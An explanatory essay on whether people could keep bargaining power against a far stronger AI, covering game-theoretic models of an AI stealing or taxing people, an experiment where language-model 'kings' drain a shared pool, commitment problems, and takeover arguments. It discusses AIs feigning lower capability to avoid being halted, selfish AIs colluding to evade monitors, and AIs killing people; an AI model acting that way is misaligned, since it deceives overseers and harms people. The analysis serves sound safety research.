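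Electricity prices can fall when a new customer helps to pay for power lines and power stations, which account for much of the cost of electricity. New power stations also tend to produce electricity more cheaply than old ones.

Companies may choose to build where electricity is cheap, which would make data centres appear to lower prices. To avoid this problem, Watten and colleagues used the length of the motorways planned for each state in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for population and income, these plans affected electricity prices only by influencing where companies later built data centres. The link between the plans and data centres is fairly weak. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, an institute partly funded by electricity companies. Watten and colleagues also warn that data centres could raise prices instead if electricity supply can't keep up with demand.

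There are signs that data centres have begun to raise electricity prices. E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* reports an estimate from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that American electricity prices rose 2.5% faster than inflation in 2025, after years of roughly keeping pace with it. That figure alone doesn't show that data centres were the cause. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, describes large regional differences. The Berkeley laboratory found a different pattern in the area run by PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, than elsewhere. Researchers at Georgia Tech found a small average rise in prices in some counties after their first data centre opened. Rutgers' *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) concludes that they mostly aren't yet.

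The best evidence about the next few years comes from a model of Texas. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assumes companies build all 371 data centres announced there, which would draw up to 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, households pay 1.64 cents more per kWh in summer, or about $20 a month for a home that uses 1,200 kWh a month. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather the model uses. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new power lines. Companies often announce projects they never build, and with half as much new demand the wholesale part shrinks by more than a third.

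The increase also depends on how easily supply can grow, and falls to 0.92 cents if companies can build gas power stations beside the data centres. Rules about who pays matter too, since households would pay 1.87 cents more if data centres didn't share the cost of the power lines. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore fit the economic models, in which new demand hurts people most when nobody can expand the supply of what they need.

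An extra $20 a month would be hard on a poor family, but it is far below a price that no wage could cover. Data centres still use a small share of American electricity, regulators can decide how to divide the costs, and builders can still add power stations. None of these studies measures the price of land or food. They are good evidence that AI's demand need not raise people's costs while supply can grow, but weak evidence about an economy where machines buy most of the energy and supply can barely grow.

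## What a party too strong to be punished would still leave

High rents and electricity bills endanger people even when the law protects their property. If an AI were far stronger than any government, it could ignore the law, and people could not punish it.

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought compassion would oblige us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and our permission would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

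Hume's reason was that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Two neighbours who can hurt each other both gain by respecting each other's property, but someone who never suffers for taking what he wants gains nothing from the rule. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier reads the passage as limiting justice to a society of rough equals.

Hume thought that people stand in this relation to animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine the same relation between the two peoples, and to abandon compassion as well as justice. Compassion failed to protect people then, and it offers no protection from an indifferent AI, which has none.

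Hume was more hopeful about women. In many countries they could own nothing, but he thought they could usually break up the alliance of men against them. He credited their charm, which is no longer a convincing explanation, but weak groups do often gain when the strong are divided.

Hume assumed that the strong never lose anything by using such power. Henry Thompson, whose example is an indifferent AI that wants zinc, argues that they often would. Thompson begins with an AI that people can still punish, then removes their protections one at a time.

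### Punishment and escape

In Thompson's first model, the AI either buys zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. The AI gains most from an unpunished theft, but it would rather buy than be punished. Suppose people would lose 10 from a theft. If they would lose 6 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will do it, and the AI, expecting this, buys. If they would lose 15 by doing so, they will let the theft go, so the AI steals.

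Thompson accepts that people would put up with some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime. But people have more reason to punish theft than a single round suggests, because the AI could steal again. If it could steal 10 every month, it would be worth spending 15 once to stop it.

The second model removes punishment but adds rival AIs, each controlling its own area. The local AI can now buy, steal everything, or skim, which means taking only part of the zinc. If it steals everything, people permanently move some of their production to a rival that takes less. A patient AI therefore skims little enough to make staying worthwhile, an arrangement Thompson calls a "market for theft".

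People can move their skills and tools, but not their fields and mines. If the AI mainly wants the land, it gets it when they leave. They also need somewhere better to go. Thompson suggests that a rival AI might need less zinc or be more benevolent, but rivals might also agree not to compete for people.

### Taxing instead of taking everything

In the third model, people face a single dominant AI and can't leave. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles down to rule a territory has a stake in its future output. The bandit gains more by taxing his subjects every year than by robbing them once, because people who expect to lose everything produce little.

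The AI's choice between taking everything and taxing depends on four quantities. If it takes everything, it gets *S* in the first year and a smaller amount, *s*, each later year from the people it robbed. If it taxes, it gets *T* every year. The discount factor δ (delta) is what a unit next year is worth to the AI compared with a unit now.

Taxing forever is worth T + δT + δ²T + …, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus a discounted stream of *s*, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

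T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right side is the extra amount the AI gets this year by stealing. The left side is what it loses next year because the theft reduces output, discounted for the wait. The same condition applies to skimming in the second model, where *s* is what the AI can still get after people have moved.

Suppose the AI can take 100 this year and 10 in each later year, or tax 40 every year. It taxes if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. If buying zinc would leave it with a net gain of 5 a year, its choices are worth the following:

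| Discount factor δ | Buying every year | Taxing every year | Stealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 110 |
| 0.67 | 15 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 400 | 190 |

Buying is the AI's worst choice in every row. Thompson assumes the AI gets more by skimming or taxing than by paying the market price, so in his second and third models it never trades, however patient it is. If people make 100 a year, they keep 60 and get nothing for the other 40. They avoid ruin, but they have fewer options than before, because they can't refuse to pay and can't save for anything the AI might take. In the third model, they have no choices to make.

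Thompson thinks a far stronger AI would probably be patient, because it could keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects to live forever may still want resources early. If its machines could double every year, one unit now would become two next year, so it would value a unit next year at half of a unit now. In the example, that AI would steal. An AI that saw a 40% chance each year of losing its hold on people to a rival would also steal, because its discount factor δ could be no higher than 0.6.

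Even a patient AI might leave people very little. If it could take 90 a year without discouraging production, it would prefer taxing to stealing at any δ above 0.11. So a heavier tax makes the condition easier to satisfy.

Thompson takes the tax as given, but an AI would choose whichever rate brought in the most. Suppose untaxed people produce 100, and each percentage point of tax reduces their output by 1. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50%, when people produce 50 and hand over 25. They keep the other 25, a quarter of what they had before. If they had to keep working to survive, their output would fall less and the AI could take more.

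The AI might also help people produce more. If it raised their output from 100 to 300 and took 180, they would keep 120, more than they had before the AI existed. Thompson suggests the AI might even accept a fixed limit on its taxes, as some kings did, because people invest more when they expect to keep the returns.

Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, so he sees the AI's self-interest as "a shield against gratuitous cruelty". But self-interest would not prevent profitable cruelty. Slaveholders in the American South fed and housed the people they enslaved, and also whipped them to make them pick more cotton.

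Some researchers want to make AI safer by building AIs that care only about the near future, since such AIs should be less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns, based on the patience condition, that if one of them did become powerful, it would steal from people, whereas a patient AI would tax them. He is right about an AI that already has power, but a short-sighted AI would also have less reason to spend years acquiring it.

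### Payment for goods that do not exist yet

In Thompson's last model, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many strong AIs have insecure claims to the same zinc. It has no future taxes to lose, so it will seize any large stock it finds. People respond by making only enough zinc for themselves and offering to make more if the AI pays first. Even Hume's creatures, who had to give up whatever we wanted, couldn't give up goods they hadn't made.

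The AI pays in advance if the delivery, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as leaving people alone and doing something else. Suppose the zinc would be worth 50 on delivery, and the AI could gain 40 now by doing something else. It pays if it values a unit at the time of delivery at 0.8 or more of a unit now. People deliver because the AI would otherwise return and take what little they have.

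Of the three models without effective punishment, this is the only one in which the AI buys anything, and people do as well in it as they would in an ordinary market. But Thompson doesn't let the AI force people to work. An AI that can come back to collect a debt may also be able to check that people have met a quota. People can withhold future output only if they can survive the AI's retaliation.

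### An AI that does not want what people make

Thompson's models all assume that people can supply something the AI wants. He justifies this in a footnote by citing comparative advantage, so his argument, like Noah Smith's, depends on human work staying valuable.

The patience condition changes if the AI can use people's mines and land itself. Suppose it could get 50 a year from them without people, instead of the 10 it would get from people it had robbed. Taxing would then be better for the AI only if δ × 50 ≥ 60, which is impossible because δ is less than 1. At a δ of 0.9, taking everything is worth 550 and taxing is worth 400. At 0.99, taking everything is worth 5,050 and taxing 4,000, so a more patient AI has more reason to take everything, as it could in the earlier choice between trading and taking.

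Thompson concludes that full confiscation happens only if punishment, escape and patience all fail to prevent it. This conclusion holds only if the AI gains more from people's continued work than from using their property without them.

Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people have. It would have little reason to rob them, but its activities might still do them great harm. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, following the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that two sides can bargain over a harm if reaching and enforcing an agreement costs little. He writes that the greater the harm, the more reason people have to find a way to pay.

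Suppose waste heat from the AI's machines would cost people 1,000, and cooling the machines would cost the AI 30. People would gladly pay 100, or even 900, for the cooling. But if the AI wants nothing they own or make, no payment from them is worth 30 to it. A greater harm would make people willing to pay more, but it wouldn't give them anything the AI would accept.

Suppose the AI does want electricity, and people have 50 units. They could offer 35, which would leave the AI with a gain of 5 after the cost of cooling. But it could also take all 50 and let the machines run hot, which would be better for it if the seizure cost less than 45. For the bribe to work, people need something that the AI wants but can't simply seize. Future work might qualify, since they could supply it in instalments for as long as the machines stayed cool, but then the AI wouldn't be self-sufficient.

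### When settlers bought land and when they seized it

The United States dealt with Native American nations by treaty and by war. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the balance between the two changed. The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article describes frequent treaties and few battles from the country's founding to about 1830, then a shift towards war. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* dates the shift slightly later, with treaties far outnumbering battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840 and battles outnumbering treaties over the next three decades. Congress stopped making treaties with the tribes in 1871.

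One cause was a change in who paid for the fighting. Early settlers had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias, so they often preferred to buy it. After the Mexican War of the 1840s, a standing army could fight for them. Settlers who could buy a valley for 100 or conquer it for 150 would buy it. If an army bore 120 of the cost of conquest, the settlers would pay only 30 and would prefer war, even though the war would still cost 150 in total. A book review from the Independent Institute attributes to Anderson the blunter explanation that a standing army needed someone to fight.

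This supports the idea that a stronger party buys when it would lose more by fighting. But those decades also brought railways and far more settlers, so counts of treaties and battles can't isolate the army's effect. The change may also have begun around 1830, well before the Mexican War.

A treaty was not necessarily a fair sale either. Most Cherokee people rejected the Treaty of New Echota, which a small group signed in 1835, but soldiers enforced it by driving the Cherokee west, and thousands died. In a count of treaties and battles, that is one treaty and no battle. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concludes that the government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid for land. The threat of force had affected the bargains long before war became the usual way of getting land.

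Unlike the settlers, an AI would have to bear the burden of its own wars, but machines might make that burden very small. Thompson's other protections would have done little for the tribes, because most settlers wanted the tribes' land and not their work. The settlers would have lost almost nothing if the tribes had refused to produce, and would have gained the land if the tribes had moved away.

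### Villagers and armed traders in west central Africa

Thompson takes his last model from Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), a study of trade in and around Angola in the late 19th century. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland from the coast to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. The traders controlled the supply of guns, so they were often stronger than the villages they visited, and after a robbery they could leave for the coast before anyone caught them.

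The villagers kept few goods in store. Traders paid in advance for rubber still in the forest and tusks still on elephants, then waited months or years for delivery. They paid in goods such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, which villagers tended to use up before anyone could take them back. A trader also had an interest in keeping his debtors alive and stopping other caravans from robbing them. By the end of the century, producers in the interior supplied Angolan exports worth close to $4 million a year.

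Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and slaves, which they couldn't leave in the forest until a trader had paid. These villages protected themselves by charging each caravan a fee before trading. Suppose four out of five caravans trade peacefully and the fifth takes goods worth 20. A fee of 5 from each peaceful caravan would cover the loss. Those caravans would pay it as long as trade was still more profitable for them than plunder.

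Leeson's evidence comes from about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. Their reports establish that credit was common, but its purpose is partly his inference, since a hunter might also need an advance to pay for his expedition. The timing supports his inference, though. Travellers rarely mentioned such credit in the first half of the century, when slaves were a larger part of the trade, and often mentioned it later, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. A village could delay harvesting rubber, but its people were always there to be captured, so credit did little to protect them from traders who wanted captives.

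Competition between caravans also helped the villagers. One traveller complained that people who already had plenty of cloth would sell him nothing, or asked more than he could afford. Leeson writes that a caravan with a monopoly could have left villagers barely better off than they would have been without trade. A single dominant AI would have such a monopoly.

The villagers also benefited because the caravans moved on. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, King Leopold II of Belgium's agents stayed. From the 1890s, they gave villages quotas of wild rubber and held women hostage until the men delivered it. This rubber was also still in the forest, where nobody could steal it, but the agents forced people to gather it. Companies there exhausted the vines and caused a great many deaths, although a ruler protecting his future income would have preserved both the vines and the workers. The Congo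 is therefore evidence against two of Thompson's models, the one in which people withhold their output and the one in which a settled ruler has reason to spare them.

### Language models as bosses and kings

An experiment in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests whether AI agents with unequal power behave as Thompson predicts. Four copies of the same language model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent could take up to $30 per round. Whatever remained then doubled, to at most $120, but the pool collapsed if less than $12 was left. Each agent earned a third of what it took, plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool.

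In the first version, all four agents had equal power. In the second, a "boss" saw what the others had taken before choosing, but had the same $30 limit. In the third, a "king" also chose last and could take everything left. In the fourth, the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool. Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of each version. For six of them, this percentage of runs lasted all 12 rounds:

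| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A king that wanted only to earn as much as possible would have kept the pool going. Suppose the other three agents take $9 each, which leaves $93. If the king takes all of that, it earns 31 and the game ends. If it takes $33, it earns 26 that round, and the remaining $60 doubles back to $120. By doing this every round, it can earn 312 in all. These numbers easily satisfy Thompson's patience condition, so a self-interested king should take only part of what is left each round.

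GPT-4o's kings came close to this. On average, they took about 30% of what the others left, and the pool lasted in all five runs. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about 96%, and the pool collapsed in the first round every time. They seem to have understood the game, because on a separate set of questions all six models chose the sustainable strategy over an immediate grab at least 92% of the time. The word "king" doesn't explain the result either, since both models behaved much the same when Borah called the strong agent "Agent D".

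The experiment is weak evidence about trade, because the weaker agents had nothing to sell, couldn't leave and couldn't punish the king. It tested only the king's choice between skimming and taking everything. It also had only five runs per model, and some of the models date from 2024. A far more capable AI might be much better at pursuing its long-run interest. But Thompson's argument depends on the AI doing so, and most of these kings ruined themselves along with everyone else.

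## Whether a bargain lasts once the AI needs people less

An AI that still needs people has a reason to offer them decent terms. If it needs them less every year, that reason weakens, and people who expect this may want to act before it does.

### A promise that both sides would want

Suppose people and an AI share 100 units a year. This year people get 40, because the AI needs their work. Next year it will need them much less. It could then get 90 by seizing everything, with the other 10 lost in the struggle, so it will leave people at most 10. People can still halt the AI's development this year, but the damage would leave only 75 units a year to share, 30 for people and 45 for the AI.

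People would rather have 30 than 10, so they halt, which wastes 25 units a year. If the AI promised people 35 and kept its word, they would get 5 more than they do by halting, and the AI would get 20 more. Any promise between 30 and 55, if kept, would leave both sides better off than halting.

But next year the AI could cut the payment from 35 to 10, and by then people would have lost their chance to halt. An indifferent AI would make the cut because it would gain 25. People can work this out in advance, so the promise doesn't change their minds.

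A party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms later. This is the commitment problem, which political scientists developed to explain wars. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), stresses that the problem can arise even if each side understands the other perfectly and both would like to avoid a fight. The weakening side may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger.

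One of Fearon's examples is the First World War. In 1914, German leaders were worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to endanger Austria-Hungary by pressing too hard in the Balkans, but nothing would have held a stronger Russia to that promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war. He doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

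The AI could try paying in advance. If the arrangement lasted only one more year, an extra 20 this year would make up for a loss of 20 next year. But if people expected to lose 20 a year for ten years, they would need 200, and the AI has only 60 to give. Saving the money wouldn't help people if the AI could later seize it.

The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out when such payments fall short. The most a growing party can credibly offer is everything it has now, plus whatever it could not get by force later. Suppose a fight destroys a fraction *d* of everything, and the growing party's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ (capital delta). If both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, the weakening side is sure to fight when

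Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a fight would destroy a fifth of everything, a jump (Δ) of more than 25 percentage points within a single round of bargaining is enough to lead to one. Speed matters as well as size, so a rise of 60 points spread over many rounds need not lead to a fight.

### Strength that is hard to measure and changes fast

Barnett doubts that commitment problems would arise between people and AIs, but Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks they are especially likely. He considers AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with ours. He sets aside much stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing in a war with people. His argument therefore applies to the years when people could still fight back effectively.

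One of Goldstein's reasons is that nobody knows how to measure an AI's strength in a war. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, and there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning the remaining 80%. Each then expects to get 56% of the original resources by fighting, and no settlement can give both sides that much. If they knew their chances were equal, each would expect only 40% from fighting and would do better with an even split. Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident because they will assume AIs can only be obedient tools.

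He also expects AIs to gain strength quickly, perhaps in sudden jumps or by improving themselves. Some of the obvious things to bargain over would change how strong each side is. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can ask for more. If the AI accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker and may have to accept worse terms later. Splitting the difference therefore doesn't settle the dispute as it might in a dispute over money.

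If fighting broke out, Goldstein thinks people and AIs would have trouble limiting it. Human armies often stop at a river or a coastline, or spare civilians because they want the enemy to spare theirs. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that holds back against an all-out attack gets 0, while the attacker gets 0.3. Each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. A familiar dividing line can make both sides that confident, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or borders to match ours.

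This last reason seems weaker than the other two. Data centres and chip factories are large, expensive and hard to move, so an AI would have something like territory to protect. Goldstein himself suggests giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers that people would destroy in retaliation. But the balance of strength can still change when the targets are fixed, and a boundary that both sides accept this year may appeal much less to the stronger one in five years.

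His other proposals include limits on how fast AIs improve, a vote for AIs in democratic countries, and legal rights that would let them trade. The limits address the commitment problem most directly because they keep the shift in power small, but someone has to keep enforcing them.

### When people would halt the transition

Mohseni extends his model of people and an AI dividing resources by letting people halt the AI's progress. After the two sides agree on a division, people decide whether to let the AI become more capable and independent. Halting does no damage in the model, and both sides keep what they already have, so people halt whenever the next deal would give them less than the current one.

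He proves that if people would halt at one level of AI independence, they would also halt at any higher level at which the two sides could still reach a deal. The same holds for increases in the AI's bargaining power and in what people would lose in a conflict. If the AI could commit to a future share, people would halt only when no later division could benefit one side without hurting the other.

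In one numerical example, Mohseni makes the AI 50 times as capable between the two deals and varies how independent it becomes and how well it bargains. If the AI is indifferent to human welfare, people halt in 65% of the cases even though some later division would have been better for both sides. If it gives human welfare 80% of the weight in its decisions, the share rises to 86%, because such an AI offers people so much in the first deal that they have more to lose in the second. The wasteful halts disappear only when human welfare gets almost all the weight. These percentages are shares of the cases he chose to calculate, not probabilities, but they show that some concern for people doesn't necessarily make an AI's promise believable.

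People also have to know when to halt, and an AI may not want them to find out. Suppose that being allowed to continue is worth 100 to a highly capable AI, and that tests would catch it 30% of the time if it pretended to be less capable. It gains by pretending as long as doing so loses it less than 70. An AI that cared about people would have the same incentive, so catching an AI pretending wouldn't prove that it meant harm. The result assumes that highly capable AIs are rare enough for people to go on trusting low scores. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

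His model treats people as a single party, but a real halt would need rival companies and governments to cooperate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has called for a verifiable global way to slow or pause AI development. Governments also have a commitment problem with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to a country about to develop an AI far more capable than people. Its rivals might attack first because they couldn't trust its promises about how it would later use the AI. So people might fail to halt when halting would be best for them, or might fight one another over AI.

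### Who would enforce the promise later

Mohseni argues that people should build any device for binding an AI while they can still halt it, because people and the AI would also bargain over its terms. In the opening example, people could hold out this year for a promise of nearly 55, since the AI would get only 45 after a halt. Next year they could get at most 10. A device built today would also have to work against a much stronger AI later.

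A law could fix people's share at 35. At present, human courts and police would enforce it, but they couldn't do so against an AI able to defeat them. Mohseni points out that the enforcer would then have to be another AI or some constraint inside the AI itself. If another AI enforced the law, people's safety would depend on whether that AI cared about them or saw their legal rights as tied to its own.

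Shared ownership would give people a fraction of whatever the AI produced, so their income would grow with its output. But they would receive that income only if somebody honoured their claim to it. In 1938, Mexico took over the property of foreign oil companies that held legal rights there, and later paid them much less than they had claimed. The companies had already drilled the wells, so Mexico needed them less than it had at first. People who owned shares in an AI could be in a similar position once it could run its own machines.

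Control of chips or electricity is different because people can use it without going to court. It could also solve the problem in the example if people kept enough control over the chip supply that the AI could get only 65 by force next year, instead of 90. The AI would then be willing to leave people as much as 35 to avoid a fight. Even an indifferent AI might accept this arrangement today, since 65 is better than the 45 it would get after a halt. Fearon makes the same point about countries, which can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of their new strength.

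This protection lasts only while the AI can't produce enough chips and electricity for itself, and the AI has a reason to learn how. It also mainly benefits the people who control the supply, as in Mohseni's example of a small group controlling computing power. The threat to cut off the supply also has to be believable. If hospitals and farms relied on the AI, a cut-off would hurt people badly, and the AI might bet that they would never do it. An automatic switch would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then cause the disaster everyone wanted to avoid.

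The remaining possibility is to make keeping the promise one of the AI's own goals, so that no outside enforcer is needed. If people could check that an AI had this goal, even an AI with very different aims might gain from having it, because people would no longer need to halt its development. But nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably from its inner workings. Mohseni also counts such a built-in constraint as a form of alignment, meaning that the AI's goals agree with what people want. Relying on it therefore means giving up the claim that trade protects people whatever the AI's goals are.

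Getting one AI's goals right might not be enough, because it may have many copies and successors. Mohseni considers a population in which some AIs leave people a share of resources and others keep everything. Suppose the generous ones leave people 10%. The selfish ones will grow faster unless they expect to lose more than 10% to penalties. If monitors catch half of the selfish ones and take 40% of what those AIs have, the expected loss is 20%, and the selfish ones die out.

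That changes if the AIs monitor one another and selfish ones never report a selfish AI. Detection then becomes less likely as selfish AIs spread. Once they make up more than half the population, their expected loss falls below 10%, and they take over. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch. The monitors could be people, but people would probably get worse at catching AIs as the AIs became more capable.

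None of these devices alone would bind a much stronger AI. Control of chips and electricity comes closest because people can use it directly, so it seems the most useful during the transition. It might hold long enough for people to find a way to check an AI's goals, but assuming so would be risky.

### How much AI depends on people now

The best recent figures on AI's independence come from AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much each piece of work relied on Claude, so the ratings could contain errors that the same models would not detect.

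Anthropic was more cautious in a system card, the safety report that comes with a new model, published the same month, where it said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. A newer study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests that the pace has now roughly doubled. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff, and that METR published its findings on 5 November.

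METR estimated that Anthropic was developing models at 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of that share. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a summary of the study that METR had concluded AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models on its own.

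There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this study. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate how much the models have improved. But the study could underestimate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as saying Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

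Even if these figures were perfectly accurate, they wouldn't measure how much AI depends on people, because the output it would lose without them can be very different from the share of the work they do. Suppose AI does 99 of the 100 steps in making a new model, and people have to do the last one. People do only 1% of the steps, but without them the AI would lose 100% of the output. The Next Web reports something similar at Anthropic, where human code review began to limit progress as Claude wrote more of the code. On the other hand, if people did half the work but machines could take it over tomorrow at little cost, the AI would hardly depend on them at all.

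The figures also leave out most of the work that keeps AI running. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, and its factories rely on machines and materials from many other firms. People also build data centres, drive the lorries that supply them and repair power lines after storms. Even an AI that led all of Anthropic's research would stop running if these people stopped work for long enough.

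Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and electricity that AI needs still requires people. That would be much closer to what matters for a bargain, but it would also need to cover how quickly machines could replace those people. If robots could take over the whole supply chain within a year, an AI could depend completely on people today and still have little reason to honour a ten-year promise. People's bargaining power would also drop suddenly, which is when bargains fail in Powell's model. Progress in AI research might give some warning, since better AI could help design the robots, but nobody knows how long the factories would take to follow.

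## Whether people are cheap enough to spare without trade

Once an AI's factories could run without human help, people might have nothing left to sell it and no way to hurt it. They could still survive if the AI didn't want the resources they live on, or if sparing them took so few of its resources that a slight reason was enough.

### A tiny share of the Sun's light

Nearly all the energy and matter in the solar system lies beyond Earth, which makes up about 0.2% of the planets' total mass. A factory in orbit can have almost constant sunlight, and it could use metal from asteroids without lifting it out of Earth's gravity. Yudkowsky writes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that some supporters of rapid AI development therefore expect a far stronger AI to leave Earth alone, and he argues against this view.

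An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would lose only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for Earth. At Earth's distance *R*, the light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πR². Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of πr². Its share is therefore r²/4R², where *r* is 6,400 km and *R* is 150 million km.

People could live on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If fields turn 0.1% of sunlight into food, as in the earlier wheat example, growing enough for everyone takes about 0.5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or two trillionths of the Sun's output.

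### Asking a billionaire for $77

Yudkowsky replies that sparing people would still use some of the AI's resources, even if only a little. He compares the AI to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of that fortune would be $77. Arnault could easily afford that, but he won't send $77 to everyone who asks, because he has other uses for his money and no particular reason to prefer this one.

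An AI with an open-ended goal would be in the same position, since it could use the light from the gap to achieve a little more of its goal. People couldn't count on buying the light either, because the AI could probably make more with it than they could, as Yudkowsky argued about Ricardo's theorem. He adds that if developers could make an AI care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because Earth alone gets far more sunlight than human bodies use.

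Readers objected that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity. One thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another pointed out that people would only be asking to keep something they already had. These are fair criticisms of the example, but they all explain Arnault's generosity by what he cares about. An indifferent AI doesn't care about people, or about the difference between refusing a gift and taking something away. The comparison therefore counts against the claim that an AI would spare people just because doing so takes few resources, but it doesn't show that an AI would have no reason to spare them.

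### Starting on Earth

The figure of 4.5 parts in 10 billion applies to an AI that already has a Dyson sphere. Before that, its mines, power stations and chip factories would all be on Earth, so Earth's resources would be the first it could use. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things, as long as living things yield more energy than collecting them uses. He recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the plants and animals on a patch of land releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day.

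In less than a thousandth of a second, the Sun gives off as much energy as all of Earth's living things contain. Burning them would hardly matter to an AI with a Dyson sphere, but it might help an AI without one build it slightly sooner.

Delay would leave an AI with fewer resources because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. The reachable universe shrinks by roughly one part in five billion each year, so a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion. In a comment on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He put the total gain from killing everyone at between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

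Christiano expects the by-products of rapid industrial growth to be a much bigger danger than a Dyson sphere. Heat is one of them, since nearly all the energy machines use becomes heat. People now use about 20 terawatts, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose an AI's industry ran on nuclear power or energy sent down from space, starting at 20 terawatts and doubling every year. After eight years its heat would make Earth around 3°C warmer, and after 13 years around 70°C warmer. Solar panels on the ground would add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

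An AI could prevent this by moving its industry off Earth early, but that might slow it down. The loss would be tiny for a single patient AI but could be very large for one with rivals. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. It will then be half the size of its rival. If they divide the universe in proportion to their size, the AI that paused will get a third instead of half, even though the two together lose almost nothing. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover.

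People might also be a threat to the AI. Soares points out that people who have built one extremely capable AI could build another, which might compete with the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. Christiano agrees that a fairly weak AI might reason this way, but he thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from people with much less than a trillionth of its resources. So people seem to be in most danger early on, while the AI still shares Earth with them and can't yet be sure of winning.

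### Goals that an AI can meet in full

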